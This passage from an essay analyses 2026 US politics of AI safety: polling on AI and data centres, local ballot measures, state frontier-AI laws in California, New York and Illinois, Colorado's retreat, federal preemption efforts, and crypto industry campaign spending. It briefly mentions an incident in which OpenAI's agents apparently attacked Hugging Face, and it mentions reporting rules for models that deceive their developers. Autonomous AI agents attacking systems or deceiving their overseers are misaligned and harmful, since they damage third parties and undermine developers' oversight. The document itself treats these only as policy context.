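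The 56 per cent is best compared with the 90 per cent for the leading issues. AI also falls further than other issues when people are asked for their first choice. Corruption drops from about 90 per cent in the exit poll to 14 per cent in Echelon's June poll, a factor of six. Data centres drop from 56 per cent to 3 per cent in NBC's October poll, a factor of nearly twenty. The comparison is rough because the dates and samples differ, but it suggests that many people care about AI and few put it first.

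Reason's Christian Britschgi argues that the single-answer polls understate how much the issue matters to voters. He writes that voters mainly fear data centres will raise electricity prices, so some of their anger is counted under "cost of living". That is plausible for data centres but much less so for audits of AI models, which wouldn't lower anyone's bills.

AP-NORC's question is the closest of the five to the choice facing Congress, because it is about new AI laws. About 40 per cent wanted Congress to prioritize them, a respectable result that matches the share for investigating the Trump administration and is twice the share for supporting Trump's agenda. But it is half the share for lowering the cost of living, and lower than the shares for ending the war with Iran (about 70 per cent) and reducing the deficit (about half).

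Accounts of NBC's exit poll disagree about what its party figures measure. MeriTalk reported that 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. On another reading, the figures show how the voters who gave those answers split between Democratic and Republican candidates. The two measures are easy to confuse because they can produce similar numbers. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans had voted, MeriTalk's percentages would mean that Democrats made up 63 per cent of the Democrats and Republicans who gave those answers.

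The exact party gap is unconfirmed. The figures 65 and 39 add up to more than 100, so they can't be two parts of the same group. They could be the percentages of Democrats and Republicans, respectively, who were concerned. In that case, if Democrats, Republicans and independents each made up a third of voters, 64 per cent of independents must have been concerned for the overall figure to reach 56 per cent. That is possible, but it would put independents about level with Democrats, and in other AI polls they usually fall between the parties.

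The evidence that concern crosses party lines is better. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, but that most Republicans opposed one too. It also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. That is probably the same finding as NBC's, since the two networks have shared an exit-poll operation for years.

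### Bills, jobs, hacking and extinction

People who dislike AI don't all want the same law. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos separated their worries by asking how much risk the growth of AI posed of various harms. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gave these results for people who saw a "high risk":

| Possible harm | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
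|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | majority | majority | majority |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% | majority | majority | majority |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

The extinction question, which comes closest to the worry that people could lose control of AI systems, drew the fewest "high risk" answers. Similarly, in a 2025 Seismic poll, existential risk ranked last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. But people can think the risk of extinction is low and still want precautions, just as most people who buy fire insurance don't expect a fire. A third of the public is therefore probably too low an estimate of support for rules against such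 a disaster.

Hacking seems to be the better argument for winning Republican votes. Majorities in every partisan group rate it a high risk, and the FRONTIER Act already covers large cyberattacks by autonomous AI systems. It is unclear from the poll whether respondents were thinking of criminals who use AI or of AI agents acting on their own. A sponsor can appeal to both fears, though the bill deals mainly with developers' precautions and would not stop every criminal who uses AI.

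Job losses worry almost as many people, but audits and incident reports would do little about them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, met young union members in Michigan who feared that AI would eliminate the careers they were training for. When asked at Newsweek's event how policymakers should respond, he said he didn't think anyone had a robust set of answers yet.

Concern about children leads to yet other bills, such as limits on chatbots for minors. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, told the same audience that he understood the idea of starting with children but wanted to "go big", with product-liability rules and an agency able to evaluate AI systems before deployment. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that liability law could handle some specific harms but would be inadequate for an existential risk. He pointed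 to two further safeguards, testing before deployment and incident reporting, the second of which the FRONTIER Act already includes.

People also oppose data centres for a mixture of reasons. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 per cent opposed construction in their own communities, including 76 per cent of Democrats, 67 per cent of independents and 52 per cent of Republicans. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes how respondents explained their views in their own words. Environmental damage came up most, at 28 per cent, followed by quality of life at 15 per cent. Distrust of AI and its industry accounted for 13 per cent, and utility costs for only 10 per cent.

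The last figure is surprising because commentators often blame electricity prices for the backlash. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes candidates combining affordability, data centres and rising electricity rates into one story. People may accept that story when a pollster or candidate offers it but think first of water or noise when they answer freely. The categories also overlap, since the researchers counted one answer that mentioned "energy issues" under quality of life. Even so, the 13 per cent who distrust AI are the only group in this list whose complaint a frontier safety law would directly address.

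Safety advocates disagree about what to do with this mixture. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are the issues that will bring people to protests, and that Congress will write its AI laws to suit whichever organized groups show up. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement that took up every AI grievance would drop the catastrophic risks when bargaining over a bill. He also thinks the causes that draw crowds, such as data-centre moratoriums, don't necessarily make good policy. The polls support McCoy's view of what attracts people, but they give little reason to think those people would insist on audits of frontier models if Congress offered them cheaper electricity instead.

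### What the ballot measures tested

On 3 November, voters in various localities decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, Mills reported, and rejected 13 that would have supported or facilitated construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for data centres and other developments. (Reason's count, published the day after the election, had two exceptions.)

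These results are stronger evidence than a poll in one respect, because people cast real votes with local consequences. They also can't be due to voters' habit of rejecting measures they don't understand, because opponents of data centres won both when they needed a "yes" and when they needed a "no". Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

The places that voted on data centres are not a representative sample of the country. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) pointed out that data-centre regulation was absent from most ballots. A measure is most likely to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a fight. Mamo warned against treating the opposition as a national mandate, since some areas want the investment.

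The measures also concerned land use. Someone who rejects a data centre near a school may have no view on whether OpenAI should hire an outside auditor, and an AI developer could pass every audit and still build there. Voters also lose little by saying no, because they keep the services that data centres run even if their town refuses to host a new one. When Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, told focus groups that these buildings support GPS and Netflix, some participants replied that those already seemed to work fine.

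Attitudes to data centres and to AI are related. According to CBS News, voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose having a data centre nearby, while those who expect AI to help society are more open to one. Some of Buchanan's participants wondered whether data centres would expand surveillance. The ballot results therefore suggest that the public distrusts the industry and would probably not punish a legislator for regulating it. They don't show that it would reward a vote for the FRONTIER Act. Even the data centre bill that the House passed almost unanimously stalled in the Senate.

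### Did the issue move votes?

The evidence that data centres helped Democrats is mostly correlational. In the August survey, 48 per cent of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Among all registered voters, Democrats led by only 43 to 37 per cent several months before the election, according to Pew Research Center's *Midterm voting preferences by race and ethnicity, age, and other demographics* (2026).

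Much of that gap would exist even if data centres had changed nobody's vote. If 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans always voted for their own party and opposed data centres at the rates in the survey, 76 Democrats and 52 Republicans would be opponents, and those opponents would vote Democratic by 59 to 41 per cent. The researchers still found a link between opposition and Democratic voting after adjusting for partisanship, ideology and demographics, but that link could run in either direction. Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres all year, and some of their supporters may have adopted the position because their party did.

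Advocacy groups make larger claims. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Climate Power, which campaigns for action on climate change, publicized a Hart Research exit poll showing Democrats with a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. That figure is closer to a measure of support than of votes gained, because a party can have a large advantage on an issue that decides few votes.

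However, shortly before the election, campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centres were performing poorly. An analysis cited by Reason also found that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Britschgi attributes this to Republicans also having turned against data centres, which meant the issue no longer distinguished the candidates. Alternatively, Democrats in harder races may have been more willing to try the message, in which case their weaker results would be poor evidence of its effect.

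If Britschgi is right, an issue can change what politicians do without changing who wins. Mamo noted that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centres as the election approached. A shift by officials of both parties may help someone trying to pass a law more than a few thousand votes for one side would. However, when a candidate changes position shortly before an election, it can be hard to tell whether more than their campaign message has changed.

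An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would describe two candidates to a large sample of voters and randomly vary whether one of them supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, keeping everything else the same. The difference in how many people choose that candidate would be the effect of the position. A fuller version, called a conjoint experiment, would also randomly vary party, experience and positions on other issues, to show whether the AI position still affects voters' choices when the candidates differ in these ways too.

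None of the polls above tested vote choice in this way, so none gives an effect size for a candidate's position on AI safety. Such tests need large samples because the likely effects are small. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who would choose the candidate anyway and d is the effect to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect. With p at 0.5 and an effect of two percentage points, each group needs about 9,800 people. A survey of 1,000 people split in half could reliably detect only effects of about nine points, which would be enormous for a single issue.

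Even a good experiment would probably overstate the effect, because respondents read the candidate's position just before they choose. In a real campaign, many voters never hear the position, and opponents tell them something else.

### Incidents as triggers for legislation

Salience can also change suddenly. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how issues reach the top of the federal government's agenda and described three separate streams of activity. Officials notice problems, specialists work out proposals, and political conditions change with elections and the national mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to join the three streams. Windows close quickly, so the advocates who benefit usually have a proposal ready.

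In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are one thing that opens policy windows. He defined them as sudden, relatively rare events that cause harm or suggest greater harm to come, are concentrated on a place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. He compared how Congress responded to hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the response depended heavily on whether an organized community already existed to use the event. Scientists and engineers pressed for specific measures to reduce future earthquake damage. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

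The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 meets part of Birkland's definition because it was sudden and novel, and suggested that greater harm could follow. But the direct victim was a company that most voters had probably never heard of, and nobody died. By Birkland's account, such an event should influence specialists and legislators more than the public.

The polls are consistent with that. In June, before the attack, 1 per cent of Echelon's respondents named AI as their top issue. In November, 1 per cent of Cygnal's respondents said AI had driven their vote. The pollsters and wording differ, and the figures are too small to compare precisely, but a large jump in salience should have been visible. The 73 per cent who saw a high risk of AI hacking in October may include people whom the attack alarmed, but it is impossible to tell how many without an earlier poll that asked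 the same question.

Opposition to data centres rose during the year from 49 per cent in an earlier Annenberg poll to 61 per cent in the summer, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. The attack probably did not cause the rise, because local disputes about noise, water and electricity were already spreading and candidates had taken them up.

The picture in Congress is different, though the timing of a few prominent bills is weaker evidence than a full count of bills introduced before and after July. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft, not the attack, though the attack strengthened its sponsors' case. The bill to ban superintelligence followed in September, but it came after a summer of campaigning as well as the attack. As Kingdon's theory roughly predicts, the attack helped people who already had a draft bill or a cause, while the political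 conditions for passing a law were still missing.

Even in a more receptive Congress, an incident would not determine which proposal wins, because supporters of audits, a shutdown power, a complete ban and a single national standard could all cite it as proof that they were right.

One of Birkland's cases involved a dispute much like the one over AI preemption. For more than a decade before 1989, Congress had failed to agree on a law about liability for oil spills, partly because members disagreed over whether it should override stricter state laws. In March of that year, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and television showed oil-covered birds and beaches. Seventeen months later, the president signed the Oil Pollution Act, which allowed states to impose stricter liability.

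## Passing AI safety laws outside Congress

Some states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but Congress has passed nothing comparable. California enacted its law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026.

In 2025 state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that Broadband Breakfast reported. That is about 12 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for bills of all kinds in Congress. The comparison overstates how much easier it is to pass AI safety laws in the states, since many of the states' AI laws deal with narrow subjects such as deepfakes and very few with frontier developers.

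### Why states moved first

Democrats held the governor's office and both legislative chambers in all three states, so they chose the committee chairs, set the legislative calendar and decided whether to sign bills.

Most state chambers also have nothing like the US Senate's 60-vote rule, but this probably mattered less. California's Assembly passed the 2025 law by 59 to 7 and its Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), so more than 70 per cent of each chamber's members voted yes. The Illinois law passed by 52 to 5 and 110 to 0, according to anintent (2026), a website that credits the count to NBC News. All four votes would have met a three-fifths requirement. Party control mattered earlier, when the bills needed a hearing.

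Opponents of a federal bill need to stop it in only one place, whereas supporters of state laws can start wherever they have allies in office. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this choice of where to pursue a policy "venue shopping" in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). CCIA, a tech trade group, opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it.

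Supporters don't need to win in all fifty states, because developers will sell the same models everywhere. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 per cent of the US AI market. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three states' AI safety laws similar enough to amount to a national compliance standard (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

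Some state legislators would have preferred a federal law. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier bills and later ran for Congress, said in 2024 that he probably wouldn't have proposed the first if Congress had acted, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk*.

### California's veto and second attempt

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have made developers write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state Board of Frontier Models. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of his second bill, summarizes these duties.

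In August 2024 Wiener weakened SB 1047 to get it through the Assembly. He dropped a penalty for perjury and a proposed Frontier Model Division that would have received developers' safety plans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, instead of the "reasonable assurance" required earlier, and the attorney general lost some power to sue before any harm occurred, as Consumer Watchdog noted. Anthropic had requested several of the changes. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI still opposed the bill and said the amendments looked more like optics than substance.

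The same day, eight California Democrats in the US House urged Governor Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. One of them was Lofgren, who now hopes to chair the House Science Committee. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He agreed that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing, but wanted rules based on evidence. He then convened a group of experts, and Wiener built SB 53 on their report.

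SB 53 was always narrower than SB 1047, but in July 2025 it still required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an industry of AI auditors time to grow. That requirement had been removed by September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". For example, the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

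One change to a definition may matter as much as the audits. The July text would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The final text requires them to report theft of weights or loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would probably not have counted as a reportable loss of control. It might have counted under a separate category, for models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk.

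The legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 53, but Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second a year later to the day. His written objections to SB 1047 would have been a poor guide to that decision. He had complained that it covered only the largest models, yet SB 53 also covers only models above a computation threshold, and it puts its main duties on companies with high revenue. SB 53 does require much less of those companies than SB 1047 would have. Before he signed, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that the bill drew on a report he had commissioned.

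### New York's rewrite and the Illinois audit

In New York, the decisive bargaining came after the legislature had voted. The governor there can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to pass a second one amending it. The promise is not legally binding, but no legislature has broken one, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025). Governor Hochul has demanded such changes to about one bill in seven.

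Hochul objected that the RAISE Act lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed replacing it with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the sponsors, Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, won some concessions. Developers must report most safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, even if they only reasonably believe that one has occurred. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law and can write further rules, so the requirements could become stricter without another vote.

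The sponsors lost their ban on releasing unsafe models and a test of company size based on computing costs. Without that test, a start-up that has raised billions but has little revenue is exempt from the main duties. Maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. Cooley also reports that the bill legislators passed had required a yearly outside audit, though City & State's account of what the sponsors lost doesn't mention an audit.

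Illinois started from the laws Newsom and Hochul had signed and added an audit requirement. On the day the House passed SB 315, Governor JB Pritzker announced that he would sign it (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), so there was no rewrite like New York's. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor each year, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits don't start until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

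| Text | Yearly outside audit | Ban on releasing dangerous models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | Yes | Yes | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, July 2025 | From 2030 | No | Narrowed in September |
| California SB 53, final | No | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Yes, according to Cooley | Yes | Signed on condition of a rewrite |
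| New York RAISE Act, amended in March 2026 | No | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 2028 | No | Signed in July 2026 |

Perhaps Illinois kept the audit requirement because two other states had already accepted everything else in the bill, so opponents had less to attack. Another possible reason is that none of the leading frontier developers has its headquarters there, so Pritzker had less reason than Newsom to worry about driving them away. Three states are too few to tell which explanation is right. The Hugging Face attack was not a factor, because it happened a few days after Pritzker signed the bill.

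Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

### Colorado's retreat

A law can also lose its main duties after the governor has signed it. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the first broad state law on AI, covered high-risk uses, such as decisions about jobs, housing and health care, and did not single out frontier models. Its central provision was a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that supports strong state laws.

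The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, so its opponents had two years to fight it. An attempt to amend it failed in 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged it in court, and in April 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, and relies mainly on notices, documentation and consumer rights.

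Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado Senate majority leader, sponsored both laws. He told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time. Democrats held the governor's office and both chambers throughout, so a change of party can't explain the retreat. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes it to wider concern about overregulation, and cites the Trump administration's attempts to override state laws and the EU's decision to delay parts of its own act. These pressures overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

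The Illinois audit requirement faces the same danger, because its opponents have 18 months to weaken it before the first audit. There is also no settled view of what such an audit should measure, a question CCIA president Matt Schruers raised in December.

Democrats won full control of six more states in November's elections and will hold 30 governorships, according to Lau and colleagues. That gives supporters of safety laws more states where they can try to pass them. But the Democratic governors Newsom, Hochul and Polis each blocked or weakened an AI bill that a Democratic legislature had passed.

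### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress came close to blocking state AI laws in 2025, because the budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on them needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, but that margin overstates the opposition. Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, had negotiated a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. After she withdrew her support and the deal collapsed, he also voted to remove it. Some of the 99 might therefore accept a milder form of preemption.

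President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome would also lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

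The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC published a proposal on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late. The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC argues that a developer deceives its users if it secretly changes a model's truthful answers to serve some other purpose, so a state law that requires such changes conflicts with federal law and is overridden. The FTC (2026) used Colorado's 2024 act as its example, although Polis had signed the act's replacement seven weeks earlier.

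The digital rights group EFF (2026) replied that the FTC cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not displaced, and that letting the agency judge the accuracy of AI outputs would violate the First Amendment. *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026) reports that even some supporters of preemption doubted the proposal would work. The theory also barely applies to frontier safety laws, because publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident doesn't change a model's answers.

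By late November 2026, none of these efforts had produced a federal statute. The president can use the Justice Department to pressure states, as he did in Colorado, but he needs Congress to override their laws as a whole.

### One national rule or several state laws

Industry's main argument for a national rule is that state laws can conflict. At a panel on 1 December, Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. He also said that states might define AI products differently, and that smaller businesses might leave states where compliance becomes too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

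CCIA expects preemption to save the federal government $600 billion, but about $561 billion of that, or 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue. Its chief economist assumed that preemption would make businesses adopt AI faster and that adoption would make them more productive, so they would pay more tax. If preemption sped up adoption only half as much as he assumed, most of the saving would also fall by about half. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the three frontier laws.

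Those laws differ, but they rarely conflict. Both New York and California require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For other incidents, a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's. The audit Illinois requires doesn't violate any rule elsewhere. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from most of the duties. California and New York let developers meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state approves it. Still, every new state law adds forms and deadlines, and New York's regulator could widen the differences by issuing its own rules.

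Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House opposed in February, defended the states as "laboratories of democracy" that can give Congress examples to build on. He thinks three years of preemption would be far too long in a field that changes quickly. But he would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks that frontier laws address. Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts.

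Fiefia's concession points to a better argument for a national rule than cost. Federal agencies hold most of the classified knowledge about biological and nuclear weapons, so a state official may be unable to judge whether a model would help someone build one. That is a reason for Congress to pass a good law, but it doesn't justify removing state laws before then.

### Agenda control in the European Union and Britain

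The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, could propose the act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then had to approve it, but no single government had a veto. Once the Commission had decided to regulate AI, opponents could bargain over the act's contents but could not keep the issue off the agenda.

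The Commission can also propose to loosen a law. It did so in November 2025, and EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay parts of the act. Duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, will now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay left the separate duties on developers of general-purpose models in place. As in Colorado, lawmakers loosened rules on high-risk uses before companies had to comply with them.

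In Britain the government has the votes to pass a law but has not introduced one. Labour promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, and in 2024 it won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. A British government with a majority controls most of the parliamentary timetable and seldom loses a vote on its own bills. Yet the UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A bill from an ordinary member would have little chance unless ministers gave it parliamentary time, so advocates there gain more from persuading a few ministers than from winning extra seats. For now, the government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models only with their developers' voluntary agreement.

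## Lessons from crypto, pandemic preparedness, climate, guns and nuclear weapons

Elections matter more to an AI safety bill in the United States than in Britain. American campaigners in other fields have tried several strategies. The crypto industry and a group of donors worried about pandemics spent millions on candidates. Climate groups bargained with companies, gun groups organized voters, and opponents of nuclear weapons held referendums and marches.

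Cases like these can easily mislead. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed that researchers who study only successes can mistake something the successes share for their cause. Suppose 50 groups spend heavily on primaries and five of them get the law they want. Anyone who studies only those five will see that every winner spent heavily, and will miss the 45 groups that did the same without success. Crypto, pandemics, climate, guns and nuclear weapons include failures as well as successes, but all five are famous, so they still leave out campaigns that failed before anyone noticed them. The conclusions also depend on when the cases are judged, since crypto's strategy looked brilliant in July 2025 and much less so in November 2026.

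### Crypto's two elections

The crypto industry turned to elections because it was losing to a regulator. After the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) imposed more than $6 billion in penalties in 98 crypto cases, according to Reuters' *Crypto blitzes midterms with $176 million to support allies* (2026). Companies wanted laws that would define what they could do and give most oversight to a smaller agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In 2023 they launched Fairshake, a super PAC funded mainly by the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and by Andreessen Horowitz, which also backs Leading the Future.

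Reuters puts Fairshake's spending in the 2024 elections at $196 million, while Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state* gives about $133 million. The larger figure probably covers all spending by Fairshake and its affiliates, and the smaller one probably covers only spending for or against particular candidates.

The crypto industry spent the most in Ohio. *US congressional races where crypto is hoping for big payoffs* (Lang, 2024) reports that it spent $40.2 million there to help the Republican Bernie Moreno beat Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. The industry also spent about $10 million each supporting two Democrats running for the Senate, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, and another $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. All three candidates the industry supported won, and Porter lost.

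The strategy worked partly because most voters didn't care about crypto. Fairshake's advertisements barely mention it and are often about taxes or immigration. A politician could therefore side with the industry without losing many votes, and might gain millions of dollars in support or avoid millions in attack ads.

Brown's defeat is weak evidence that crypto money changed the result. He lost by just under four points in a state that Trump carried by about eleven, and he might have lost without the industry's spending. But other senators couldn't be sure he would have lost anyway. They had seen a committee chairman lose after the industry spent $40 million against him, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

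The crypto industry got its first big law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It sets federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar, and requires issuers to hold safe reserves against them. It passed the Senate by 68 to 30 and the House by 308 to 122. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) describes the law as a result of Fairshake's spending, which is probably true in part. But Trump also wanted the law, and the House had passed a broader crypto bill with 71 Democratic votes in May 2024, months before the general election in which Fairshake did most of its spending. The money seems to have sped up a bill that already had support in both parties.

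The Clarity Act, the bill the industry wanted most, would have divided oversight between the two agencies. It passed the House by 294 to 134 in July 2025 and cleared the Senate Banking Committee by 15 to 9 the following May, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *CLARITY Act* (2026). On 15 September 2026 the full Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing it, eleven short of the 60 votes it needed. No Democrat voted in favour. The industry had helped elect both Gallego and Slotkin to the Senate, and Gallego had supported the bill in committee, but neither voted for it.

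WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that Democrats objected mainly to the bill's ethics clause, which they thought was too weak to stop a president from profiting from crypto. Trump had disclosed that he and his family earned $1.4 billion from crypto in a year. Community banks also opposed the bill because it would have let crypto companies pay customers something like interest. Campaign money had gotten the industry lawmakers' attention when crypto was a technical subject that few people were fighting over, but it could not hold Democratic votes once the bill became a fight about Trump.

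Fairshake responded by backing only Republicans in Senate races, although it still supported House candidates of both parties. Democrats then won the Senate. In Ohio, Brown ran again and beat Jon Husted by 49.7 to 45.5 per cent with nearly all votes counted, even though crypto groups had spent more than $64 million to stop him, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026). That was about 60 per cent more than in 2024, yet the margin moved eight points toward Brown. His opponent, the year and the national mood had all changed, so this doesn't prove that the advertisements failed, but any effect they had was smaller than the effect of those changes.

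CNA's *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (2026) reported the day after the election that Fairshake had won 29 of the 34 races it spent on, with several still uncalled. However, it had won only three of the six House races in which it spent $1 million or more. If the two races outside the House were the Senate contests in Ohio, which it lost, and Nebraska, which it won, then it won at least 25 of the other 26 House races. Most of those candidates were probably going to win anyway. Reuters' interviews with crypto strategists support this reading. They said the industry looks for candidates who already have a chance and treats the money as a way to start long relationships. Spending for access in this way produces a high win rate even if it changes no results.

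A candidate can also win despite the attacks and take office with a grudge. In the Illinois primaries, Fairshake spent over $10.1 million against Senate candidate Juliana Stratton and $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a House candidate who had raised about $500,000. Both won. Brown could now take a leading role in regulating the industry, and the investment bank TD Cowen thinks the Clarity Act is unlikely to progress for two years, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink* (2026). But the GENIUS Act remains law, and crypto companies can continue to operate under friendlier regulators until at least January 2029.

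### Carrick Flynn and pandemic preparedness

Few voters consider pandemic prevention their top issue, but hardly anyone opposes it. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a $65 billion plan to prepare for the next pandemic, and Congress funded almost none of it. Some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, concluded that the plan lacked a champion in Congress. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had worked on pandemic preparedness and AI governance, ran for a new House seat in Oregon. He was 35 and had never held office.

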